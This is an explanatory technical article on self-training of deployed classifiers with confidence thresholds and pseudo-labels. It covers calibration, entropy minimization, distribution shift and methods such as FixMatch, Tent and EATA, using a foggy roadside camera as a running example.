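# Self-training on confident predictions in deployed models: drift, calibration and distribution shift

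## How a deployed model learns from its own confident predictions

Self-training is a machine-learning method in which a model trains on labels that it, or a copy of it, produced. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The developer trains a classifier on the labelled examples, runs it on the unlabelled ones, and adds its high-confidence predictions to the training set. These predictions are called pseudo-labels, and training treats them as true. The developer leaves out any prediction whose confidence is below the confidence threshold, written τ.

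A deployed model can run the same procedure on the inputs it receives. True labels for those inputs are expensive and often never arrive, while new inputs come in continually and slowly stop resembling the training data. It is much less clear whether the procedure works under these conditions than whether it works in the laboratory.

### The loop, in fog

Suppose a roadside camera sorts passing objects into cars, trucks and pedestrians, and its developers trained the classifier on clear days. The classifier as it stood at installation is the source model. Then fog comes in. The software processes images in batches, and for each batch it does the following:

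1. The model computes a probability for each class on each image, and the camera reports the most probable class.
2. The software compares that top probability with τ, say 0.9. Images below 0.9 play no part in the update.
3. Each remaining image gets its top class as a pseudo-label, and a step of gradient descent changes the model's parameters so that this class becomes more probable on that image.
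4. The updated model takes the next batch.

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the update as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(xₜ; θₜ). Here θₜ is the model's parameters at step t, xₜ is the current batch, α is the step size and L is a loss that depends only on the model's own outputs. The initial parameters, θ₀, are those of the source model.

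Suppose a batch has 64 images, 40 of them pass the threshold, and the model labels 36 of those 40 correctly, so precision above the threshold is 90%. The other four are trucks that looked like cars in the fog, and they enter training as cars, with the same weight as the correctly labeled images. Training on them makes the model a little more likely to label the next foggy truck as a car, and the updated model produces the next batch of pseudo-labels.

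Drift is systematic change in a model caused by its own updates, whereas distribution shift is a change in the incoming data, such as the fog. If drift continues until the updated model is less accurate than the source model, the model has collapsed. A collapsed model often predicts only a few classes. The camera's loop has no anchor, meaning anything that ties the updated model to labelled data or to the source model.

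### What the confidence number means

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If an image's logits for car, truck and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028. The largest, 0.926, is the softmax confidence, so the image would pass a threshold of 0.9.

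The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p log p summed over the classes, measures how spread out the probabilities are. With natural logarithms, it is 0.31 for the image above and 1.10 for an image where the model gives all three classes equal probability, so low entropy can stand in for high confidence. Instead of using pseudo-labels, some methods change the parameters directly to lower the entropy of predictions on unlabelled inputs, which is called entropy minimization. On a single image, lowering the entropy usually moves probability towards the class the model already prefers, whether or not it is correct. This effect is known as sharpening.

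Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that a model is right 92.6% of the time when it outputs 0.926. A model for which such guarantees do hold is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Their usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into bins Bₘ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

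ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and confidence matches accuracy exactly for the other 400, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A loop with a confidence threshold τ of 0.9 might train on just those 600, where the gap is 0.05, so an average over all bins can understate the miscalibration in the predictions used for self-training. Guo and colleagues also found that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had average confidence well above its accuracy, while a 5-layer network of an older design was close to calibrated.

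Calibration is separate from ranking, which is whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless one. A model that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated if it errs often. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

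Temperature is a single number T that makes all of a model's confidences sharper or softer. In the notation of *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), the output z becomes z/T before the softmax. With T = 2, the confidence for the car above drops from 0.926 to 0.716 and no longer passes the threshold, though "car" remains the top answer. Developers usually choose T on held-out labelled data, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the choice leaves accuracy unchanged. In self-training, however, T affects which images pass a fixed threshold and are used for training. A temperature fitted on clear days may not suit fog. Guo and colleagues assume throughout that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution.

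### Three ways the data can change

Besides fog, two other kinds of distribution shift matter for the camera, and each requires something different of its confidence. In the table, x is the image and y is the correct answer.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, p(x); the correct answer for a given input stays the same | Fog blurs the outlines of cars and trucks |
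| Label shift | The class frequencies, p(y); each class looks as it did before | A freight depot opens nearby and most of the traffic is now trucks |
| Concept change | The correct answer for a given input, p(y given x) | The road authority decides that delivery vans count as trucks |

Concept change is difficult for any method that learns without labels, because the images can look exactly as they did before. Maharana and colleagues restrict their survey to covariate shift, which they say most of the methods address. The image experiments therefore apply mainly to cases like the fog, and much less to the depot or the vans.

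### A pool, a new domain, a stream

Researchers have used self-training in three settings, and a result from one does not carry over automatically to another.

Semi-supervised learning uses a labelled set and a fixed pool of unlabelled examples. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the classic algorithm in *Self-Training*. A classifier trains on the labelled set and gives pseudo-labels to the examples in the pool on which it is confident. Those examples move into the training set, a new classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the process repeats until the pool is empty or no remaining example qualifies. Each round must take only part of the pool, because pseudo-labelling all of it in the first round would produce a classifier no better than the initial one. A low confidence threshold lets in wrong labels, but Amini and colleagues warn that a very high one relies too heavily on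 a confidence measure that a small labelled sample may have biased. The true labels remain in the loss and constrain training throughout, and the developer can test the finished classifier before anyone uses it.

Test-time adaptation uses no labelled data. A trained model updates itself on unlabelled inputs from a new domain while answering them. The best-known method, *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), minimizes the entropy of the model's predictions. It changes only the scale and shift parameters in the network's normalization layers, which make up under 1% of all parameters. In its online form, Tent updates the model after predicting each batch, so a batch affects only the answers to later batches. The new domain stays the same for the whole run.

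On a continual stream, conditions change over time. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that drives from sun into cloud and then rain, or leaves a tunnel and has its camera suddenly overexposed. In the setting Maharana and colleagues describe, each batch arrives once, nothing marks when conditions change, the original training data are unavailable, and the parameters never return to their starting values.

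"Continual learning of a deployed model" refers to this last setting, the endless unlabelled stream. The phrase can mislead, because continual learning ordinarily means learning a series of tasks with true labels for each, often while rehearsing stored examples from earlier tasks. A deployed model has neither the labels nor the stored examples. In ordinary continual learning the worry is that performance on earlier tasks will drop, but here it is that the model will lose the general competence its developers checked before they released the source model.

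### From a pattern detector to language models

The idea of training a model on its own predictions is about sixty years old. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that had to detect an unknown, unchanging pattern. When a teacher supplied the answers, the machine converged to the optimal detector. Scudder showed that when the machine used its own output instead, it no longer reached the optimum, although in practical cases it did almost as well.

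The loop had more or less its present form by 1995, when Yarowsky published *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. In one example, Yarowsky sorted 7,538 uses of the word "plant" into living plants and manufacturing plants, using two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", to label about 2% of the cases. A classifier trained on those cases, labelled more, added the ones above a probability threshold to its training set, and trained again. Over twelve ambiguous words, the best version averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-made labels. The method also removed an example from the training set if its probability later fell below the threshold, which corrected many early mistakes but not all of them. Yarowsky warned that a strong cue could become entrenched for the wrong meaning, and randomly varied the threshold to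 discourage this.

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio formalized this practice in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Their objective is the fit to the labelled data minus λ times the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled data, and setting λ = 1 gives a form of self-training. They stated that unlabelled data carry no information about the classes without some assumption about how inputs and labels relate, and they assumed that the classes are well separated. In one artificial test, the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, which broke that assumption. Cross-validation on the labelled examples then set λ close to zero, and the method did about as well as training on the labelled data alone. A deployed model has no labelled examples, so it cannot use cross-validation to detect that the assumption is wrong.

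*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) gave the term "pseudo-label" its current use. Its method labels every unlabelled image with the model's top class, without a confidence threshold, and recomputes these labels at each update. Their weight relative to the true labels starts at zero and rises gradually. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the method reduced the error from 21.9% to 16.2%.

Tent removed the labelled data. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial damage such as fog and blur, the source model had an error of 40.8% at the highest severity. Re-estimating the averages that the network uses to normalize its internal signals cut this to 17.3% without any self-training. Training on pseudo-labels above a tuned confidence threshold brought it to 15.7%, and Tent brought it to 14.3%. Self-training therefore accounts for roughly 3 of the 26.5 points by which Tent improved on the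 source model. On a harder change, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Wang and colleagues report that Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Thresholds soon returned in EATA, one of Tent's successors, which updates only on inputs whose entropy is below a preset value (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023). Since 2025, researchers have also applied self-training to language models, for instance by rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) group these rewards with pseudo-labels and point out that such updates may be used without any distribution shift, simply to make a model more capable.

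Tent used the same kind of objective when it improved results on damaged photographs and when it worsened them on house numbers. A deployed model that updates only on confident predictions can be expected to do at least as well as the frozen source model on the same incoming data only if certain assumptions hold. The camera's performance on clear days is not a fair baseline, because fog would have hurt it even without updates. According to Niu and colleagues, methods that rely on entropy or confidence need the source model to remain reasonably calibrated on the new inputs, or the updates may reinforce its confident mistakes. For the camera, enough of the predictions above τ must be right in the fog, for trucks as well as cars, and this must stay true after thousands of updates have changed the model. Its operator cannot check this from the stream alone, because checking requires true labels.

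## What a confidence threshold does to each update

One formula covers the camera's update. For a batch of N images, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ 1[max p(xᵢ) > τ] · log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the top class for image xᵢ, and the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the top probability is above τ and 0 otherwise. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially this expression for the unlabelled examples in semi-supervised learning. It also adds a term for the labelled examples, which a deployed model lacks.

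Gradient descent treats the pseudo-labels and the indicator as constants, so the threshold only determines whether an image contributes to the update. The size of that contribution depends on the model's confidence on the image.

### The push on one prediction

Suppose the camera has only two classes, car and truck. Let z be the logit of the class the model chose minus that of the other class, so the confidence is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of −log p with respect to z is −(1 − p), so a gradient descent step on the pseudo-label increases z by (1 − p) times the step size.

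A true label would also push z up by 1 − p if the prediction was right, but it would push z down by p if the prediction was wrong. If predictions at this confidence are right with frequency a, true labels give an average push of

a(1 − p) − (1 − a)p = a − p

In the foggy batch, 36 of the 40 pseudo-labels were right, so a = 0.90. Suppose the model's confidence was 0.97 on each image. True labels would give 36 pushes of +0.03 and four of −0.97, which average −0.07. Pseudo-labels give 40 pushes of +0.03. Self-training therefore makes the model more confident on images like these, whereas true labels would make it less confident.

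Nearly all of the correction in the labelled update comes from the four misread trucks, each of which pushes about 32 times as hard as a correct prediction. Self-training replaces those four pushes with small ones in the wrong direction. The average push under self-training therefore differs from the labelled average by (1 − p) − (a − p) = 1 − a, which is 0.10 here. This error equals the error rate among the predictions that pass the threshold, whatever their confidence. A threshold can shrink it only by raising the precision of the predictions that pass.

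Training on pseudo-labels makes even a calibrated model overconfident. If the model is right 97% of the time at a confidence of 0.97, then a = p and true labels give an average push of zero, but pseudo-labels still push by +0.03. The push stays positive until p reaches 1, so the loss keeps raising confidence past the correct level. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, similarly object that entropy minimization raises confidence even on images so badly damaged that a good model should remain unsure.

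The push described above is on one image's logits, but the update changes parameters that all images share. Training on a clear truck can therefore also change the model's prediction for a blurry truck from "car" to "truck". In this way, self-training can correct mistakes as well as spread them.

### Labels sampled from the model

Self-generated labels do not, on average, push the model towards overconfidence if the software draws each label at random from the model's own probabilities instead of taking the top class. At p = 0.97, it draws the top class 97% of the time, for a push of +0.03, and the other class 3% of the time, for a push of −0.97. The average push is 0.97 × 0.03 − 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.

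Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the general argument for language models. If y is an exact sample from the model's distribution p, the expected gradient is

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

This holds for any number of possible answers, whether or not the model is calibrated. On average, then, training on exact samples neither sharpens the model nor teaches it anything. Noise from individual samples and the optimizer can still move the parameters, but in no preferred direction.

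The argument fails if the software takes the top answer, because every push is then positive. It also fails if the software filters the sampled answers. Let w(y) be 1 for answers that the filter keeps and 0 for the rest. With w fixed, the expected gradient becomes ∇ Σ w(y)p(y), so the update raises the total probability of the answers that pass the filter. If the filter keeps only answers with a probability above 0.9, it keeps every sampled "car" in the two-class example and discards every sampled "truck". The average push is then 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.029, almost the same as when the software always takes the top answer. The average push would still be zero if the software selected confident images, trained on a sampled label for each and discarded none of those labels.

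Two ordinary settings in language-model training also violate the assumption. One is top-p sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens (words or parts of words) before drawing the next one. In the loop that Sumit and colleagues study, the cut-off is 0.95, so the sampler always picks a token whose probability is 0.95 or more. The other is training on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards the answer, so the answer is no longer a sample from the model's current distribution. In a single run without either setting, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat.

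### Entropy minimization

Tent uses no pseudo-labels, but its updates have a similar effect. With two classes, the entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p). Gradient descent therefore moves z away from zero in proportion to z·p(1 − p), which sharpens the prediction.

| Confidence p | Pseudo-label push, 1 − p | Entropy push, z·p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
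| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Without a threshold, pseudo-labels push hardest on the predictions closest to p = 0.5. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2022) gives this as a reason for using a threshold, since uncertain predictions are also the most likely to be wrong. Entropy minimization has a mild filter built in, because its push is zero for an undecided prediction, peaks near p = 0.82 and fades again for very confident ones. Above a confidence of about 0.78, however, it pushes harder than a pseudo-label does at the same step size, and at 0.97 it pushes more than three times as hard.

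In *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) regard the way updates shrink for the most certain predictions as a defect, which they call "reward collapse", because those predictions are usually the most reliable. When they rescaled the updates so that very certain images kept their influence, accuracy after adaptation to a single domain rose from 40.0% to 43.7% for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, but only from 53.1% to 54.0% for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network.

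A model's entropy can fall while its answers get worse. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) applies entropy minimization to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads screenshots, while it carries out tasks on websites. In every run, the entropy of its responses fell from about 0.11 to about 0.014. On one set of tasks, the model succeeded 61 times without updates and between 23 and 36 times with them. On another set, there was no clear change: it succeeded 65 times without updates and 58, 66 and 70 times in the three runs with them. The entropy curves for the two sets look alike, so an operator watching only entropy could not have told which model had got worse.

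The same thing can happen in a much simpler model. *RDumb* (2023) describes a linear classifier with two inputs, where the change in the data adds noise almost at right angles to the useful signal. Entropy minimization first moves the classifier's weights to a direction that gives high accuracy. It then keeps moving them towards a direction with lower entropy but low accuracy, because the classifier can also use the noise to make confident predictions.

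### EATA's filter

EATA combines the entropy push with a threshold and a weight. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, multiply each image's entropy loss by

S(x) = exp(E₀ − E(x)) if E(x) < E₀, and 0 otherwise

where E(x) is the entropy of the prediction and E₀ is the cutoff. They set E₀ = 0.4·ln C for a task with C classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the cutoff is 2.76 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). An even split over 16 classes has an entropy of 2.77, just over the line. An even split over 15 classes passes, although no class has a probability above 7%.

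The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of classes. EATA requires this number to be below C to the power 0.4, which is 15.8 for 1,000 classes and 2.5 for 10 classes. With two classes, the rule amounts to a confidence threshold of about 0.92. EATA's standard for a confident prediction is therefore strict when there are few classes and very loose when there are many. Entropy can also rank images differently from the top probability. A prediction that gives 65% to one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 has an entropy of 3.06, or about 21 effective classes, so EATA rejects it.

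An exactly even split gets no push because no class is ahead, but a slight lead is enough to produce one. With many classes, entropy minimization pushes the logit of class i by pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H). For example, a prediction that gives 20% to one class and 5% to each of 16 others has an entropy of 2.72, so it passes the threshold. The push on its top class is 0.22, about as strong as the push ever gets with two classes.

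EATA's weight offsets much of this. The weight is 1.05 for that prediction, compared with nearly 14 for one that splits its probability 97 to 3 between two classes. It cannot exceed 15.8, so the weighted push still vanishes as confidence approaches 1. In the two-class case, the weighting moves the peak of the push from a confidence of 0.82 to about 0.87.

EATA also keeps a moving average of the model's predictions on images it has recently trained on, and skips any new image whose prediction points in nearly the same direction as that average. This rule is meant to save computation, but it also limits how often the model trains on a class that has recently dominated the stream.

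Niu and colleagues tested both filters on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial noise. Tent, which trains on all of them, had an error of 71.6%. With the entropy filter and weight, 26,694 images passed and the error fell to 65.7%. At that error rate only 17,150 predictions were right, so at least 9,544 of the images that passed, or 36%, had a wrong top class. Adding the rule against similar images cut the number that passed to 19,121 and the error to 65.0%. The entropy filter clearly helped on this test, which had a single type of damage, although its precision was at most 64%.

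The share of images that pass the threshold varies widely. *REALM* (2023) finds that EATA trains on about 10,000 of the 50,000 images under the same type of noise, and on a much larger share of CIFAR-10 images, where entropy starts out low. *Feature Augmentation based Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that 11.85% of ImageNet-C, the full set of damaged ImageNet photographs, is usable, or about six images per class.

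An entropy threshold is partly a substitute for a threshold on gradient size, which is harder to set. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), Niu, Chen and colleagues observe that very large gradients from some images precede collapse. Excluding those images directly is difficult because the typical gradient size varies with the network and the type of damage, whereas entropy always lies between 0 and ln C for C classes. An entropy cutoff removes some of the images with large gradients, but others have low entropy and still pass.

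### What a high threshold leaves out

Making a loose filter stricter also shrinks the updates from correct pseudo-labels. By the first calculation, a correct pseudo-label at a confidence of 0.999 produces a push of only 0.001, because the model already gives the answer that the label would teach.

For a calibrated model, the average information in a true label (−log of the probability the model gave it) equals the entropy of the prediction. With two classes, this is 0.67 nats at a confidence of 0.6, 0.13 at 0.97 and 0.008 at 0.999. A true label for an image at 0.6 therefore carries, on average, about 85 times as much information as one for an image at 0.999. However, the camera's pseudo-labels at 0.6 would be wrong 40% of the time. The threshold makes the pseudo-labels more reliable by discarding the images from which the model could learn most. In fog, the images that pass are likely to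 be the ones that still look most like clear days.

The results from EATA agree with this. Niu and colleagues tried entropy cutoffs from 0.20 to 0.55 times ln 1,000, and the method worked best between 0.4 and 0.5. The strictest cutoff, 0.20, excludes any image whose prediction is more uncertain than a roughly even split over four classes. It did worse because it left too few images to learn from. Cutoffs above 0.5 let in harmful images.

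*SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) calls this the trade-off between quantity and quality. The paper illustrates it with artificial data with two crescent-shaped classes and only four labelled points. A high fixed threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch, which lowers the threshold for difficult classes, used many more pseudo-labels, but about 16% of those it used were wrong. SoftMatch replaces the cutoff with a weight. Images at or above the average confidence count fully, and the weight falls smoothly below that average.

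Another way to avoid the trade-off, used in *FixMatch* (2020), is to compute the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image, such as a flipped one, and train the model to predict that label from a heavily distorted copy. If the model's confidence in the label is 0.97 on the light copy and 0.60 on the distorted one, the image passes a threshold of 0.95 and still produces a gradient of size 0.40 on the label's logit. The label is no more accurate, so a wrong label also produces a larger gradient.

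### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold does not stay equally strict as the model changes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, analyse a model with one input, two equally common classes and a bell-shaped distribution for each. The boundary between the classes stays at the best possible place, and a slope β controls how quickly confidence rises on either side of it. Suppose the centres of the two classes are two standard deviations apart and τ is 0.95. Their formula then gives:

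| Slope β | Share passing | Right among those passing | Accuracy on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (calibrated) | 33% | 98% | 84% |
| 4 | 65% | 94% | 84% |
| 8 | 82% | 90% | 84% |

The model makes the same predictions in every row, and only its confidence changes. Each self-training step raises confidence, so a fixed threshold of 0.95 gradually filters out fewer inputs. At β = 4, τ would have to be 0.997 to admit only a third of the inputs. The analysis also shows that if one class varies more than the other, the pseudo-labels become unbalanced, and a higher threshold makes the imbalance worse.

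FlexMatch gives each class its own confidence threshold. It counts how many unlabelled examples the model assigns to each class with confidence above a fixed τ, and divides each count by the largest one. In the simplest version, the threshold for a class is τ times this ratio. If the model labels 200 images as cars and 100 as trucks with confidence above 0.95, the threshold for trucks drops to 0.475. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the count measures a class's difficulty only if the classes are equally common. A camera near a freight depot would break that condition because it would see more trucks than cars. With four labels per class on CIFAR-100, FlexMatch reduced the error from FixMatch's 46.4% to 39.9%. On photographed house numbers with 1,000 labels, it raised the error from 2.0% to 6.7%.

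FreeMatch replaces the fixed τ with a moving average of the model's confidence on unlabelled data, scaled down for classes the model predicts less often. This threshold starts at 1/C, the lowest value the top probability can take with C classes, so almost every prediction passes at first, and the filter tightens as confidence grows. Wang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a well-calibrated model's confidence reflects how much it has learned. However, self-training erodes that calibration, and FreeMatch has true labels to counteract this.

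Several methods apply moving thresholds to deployed models. Marsden and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold can suit one new domain but not a series of them, and instead use a moving average based on the square root of the batch's mean confidence. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) sets the cutoff at the mean entropy of each batch. At least one image always passes this cutoff, even if the model is wrong about every image in the batch.

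*Less is More* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) adapts FreeMatch's scheme to a continual stream with its Pseudo Labeling Filter (PLF). Like FreeMatch, PLF gives each class its own threshold, starting at 1/C. The thresholds rise with the model's confidence and are meant to fall when it drops, so that the share of images passing stays stable when conditions change. The drawback is that the filter accepts less confident predictions when, for example, fog arrives and the model is probably making more mistakes.

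Tan and colleagues measured the results on CIFAR-10-C, with 15 types of damage one after another and no reset in between. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, 89% of the pseudo-labels passed and 94% of those were right. With the full PLF method, 91% passed and 92% of those were right. Both methods therefore gave about 84 correct pseudo-labels per 100 images, but PLF gave roughly seven wrong ones instead of five. PLF still had the lower error, 14.7% against 15.9%. Part of that improvement comes from a separate term that encourages varied predictions, since the moving thresholds alone gave 15.2%. The rest cannot come from a larger number of correct labels, but it may come from which images and classes the labels belong to. The corresponding figures for ImageNet-C are hard to believe. If 86% of the pseudo-labels passed and 86% of those were right, 74% of all images would have received correct labels,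 yet the method's error there was 59.7%.

The same experiments include a fixed threshold of 1/C, which in effect filters nothing. Raising it to 0.8 reduced the error from 16.2% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 62.4% to 62.1% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C the error was 32.1% with either threshold.

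## Why thresholds work in semi-supervised learning, and what a deployed model lacks

Most of the evidence for confidence thresholds comes from semi-supervised learning, where *FixMatch* is the standard example. On CIFAR-10, with four labelled images for each of the ten classes, it reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for a network trained on labelled images alone, also with four per class. A deployed model can use the same threshold, but the threshold accounts for only a small part of such gains, and much of what produces the rest is missing from a deployment stream.

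### One training step

Each FixMatch training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. The labelled images contribute an ordinary supervised loss. For the unlabelled images, FixMatch takes pseudo-labels from lightly altered copies and trains on heavily distorted ones. The light changes are random flips and shifts of up to an eighth of the image's size. The heavy changes blank out a patch and alter properties such as colour and contrast. The threshold is 0.95, and the two losses have equal weight in most of the experiments.

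A run lasts about a million steps, so with 250 labels each labelled image appears roughly 268,000 times. An untrained network rarely reaches 0.95 confidence on any image, so at first it learns almost entirely from the true labels, and unlabelled images enter training as its confidence grows. A deployed classifier often starts with high confidence on much of its input, including some of its mistakes.

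On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, training on the labelled images alone gave an error of 41.9%, and FixMatch reduced it to 5.1%. With 4,000 labels, the error fell from 13.6% to 4.3%. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, it fell from 79.8% to 50.0%. On ImageNet, with a tenth of the images labelled and a threshold of 0.7, FixMatch had an error of 28.5%.

### The threshold's share of the gain

FixMatch varied the threshold on one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. The middle columns of this table describe the pseudo-labels at the end of training.

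| Threshold τ | Share passing | Wrong among those passing | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

At 0.25 the threshold filters out almost nothing, yet the error is only 6.4%. Raising it to 0.95 lowers the error by another 1.6 points, out of a total reduction of about 37 points compared with training on labelled images alone. The network also ends up with slightly more correct pseudo-labels per 100 images at 0.95 than at 0.25 (94.7 against 93.6), presumably because more accurate labels earlier in training produced a better network.

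The heavy distortion matters far more. When the developers trained on a lightly altered copy instead, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the loss included the true labels at every step. The roadside camera trains on the same image it has just labelled, so its update resembles the version that failed. But unlike FixMatch, it starts from a trained network, so it may not fail as quickly.

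FixMatch also depends on which images have labels. With one label per class, its median accuracy was 78% when the ten labelled images were very typical of their classes, 65% when they were moderately typical, and 10% when they were outliers. One extension adjusts the predictions so that their class frequencies match those of the labelled set, which cut the error on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 50.0% to 40.1%. The camera has no such reference, because the class frequencies in its original training data would be wrong as soon as the freight depot opened.

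### What later work changed

Later methods replaced the fixed threshold with the per-class thresholds, moving thresholds and soft weights described above, and researchers still build on them. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, proposes a correction that can be added to these methods. No single rule has become standard. *μMatch* (2026), which applies FixMatch and similar methods to electron-microscope images, identifies the threshold strategy as the most sensitive part of the procedure. Six strategies performed about equally well on one dataset, but on another the threshold had to start low, because otherwise almost no predictions passed and the network learned nothing from the unlabelled images.

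*ReCalMatch* (2026) criticizes all of these rules for estimating a prediction's reliability from the classifier's own output. It adds an outside signal based on semantic descriptions of the classes.

*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested FixMatch with two large pre-trained image models, CLIP and DINOv2, on six difficult datasets. Each model was fine-tuned with two methods that change only a small number of parameters. In all four combinations of model and method, FixMatch had a lower average accuracy than fine-tuning on the labelled images alone. With DINOv2 and the more common method, FixMatch averaged 47.6%, compared with 56.0% for the labelled images alone. SoftMatch was more accurate than fine-tuning on the labelled images alone with CLIP, but less accurate with DINOv2.

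One of their follow-up experiments resembles deployment, because self-training started from a model that was already competent. They fine-tuned DINOv2 on the labelled images and then continued with SoftMatch, keeping the true labels in the loss. Accuracy fell on all three datasets they tried, from 68.4% to 63.5%, from 44.9% to 43.9% and from 54.0% to 50.1%.

The paper's remedy uses no threshold. Several differently fine-tuned models vote on each unlabelled image, and a fresh copy of the pre-trained model trains once on the votes. This averaged between 60.5% and 61.5% in the four combinations. Training on one model's pseudo-labels, also without a threshold, averaged between 52.5% and 56.7%, about the same as training on labelled images alone. The improvement therefore came from combining models that make different mistakes, which a threshold on a single model cannot do.

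### How correct labels outvote wrong ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation, based on clusters, for why a network trained on its own labels can become more accurate than those labels. Two images are neighbours if slightly altering each one can produce the same image. Within a class, chains of neighbours connect most images, and neighbours from different classes are rare.

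Suppose the camera sees 1,000 trucks and labels 100 of them as cars, and that those 100 and their neighbours make up at least 600 trucks. Then the mislabelled trucks together have at least 500 correctly labelled neighbours. A new classifier is trained to fit the pseudo-labels while giving neighbours the same answer. If it keeps calling the 100 trucks cars, it must also call their neighbours cars, which contradicts at least 500 pseudo-labels. Calling them all trucks contradicts only 100, so the best solution corrects the mistakes.

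The property that makes this work is expansion. For class i, it requires that

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c·Pᵢ(V), 1} for every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of images in the class, N(V) is the neighbourhood of V, and c is the expansion factor, which is 6 in the example. Let ā be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. Wei and colleagues require ā to be below one third, and they require sets of up to that size to expand by a factor of more than 3. The best classifier for an objective that combines fit to the pseudo-labels with agreement between neighbours then satisfies

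new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · old error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

where μ limits the share of images that a small alteration can carry into another class, and c counts as at most 1/ā. If 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, c is 6 and μ is 0.5%, the new error is at most 5.2%. With c = 3 the first factor would be 1, and the bound would promise no improvement.

Expansion is an assumption about all the images that could occur, and a finite training set is too sparse to show it. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for it in generated images, and found correctly classified images close to typical misclassified ones.

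The theorem contains no confidence threshold. Agreement between neighbours corrects the errors, and FixMatch encourages this agreement by training on distorted copies of the inputs. A threshold can still help by removing wrong labels before the model trains on them.

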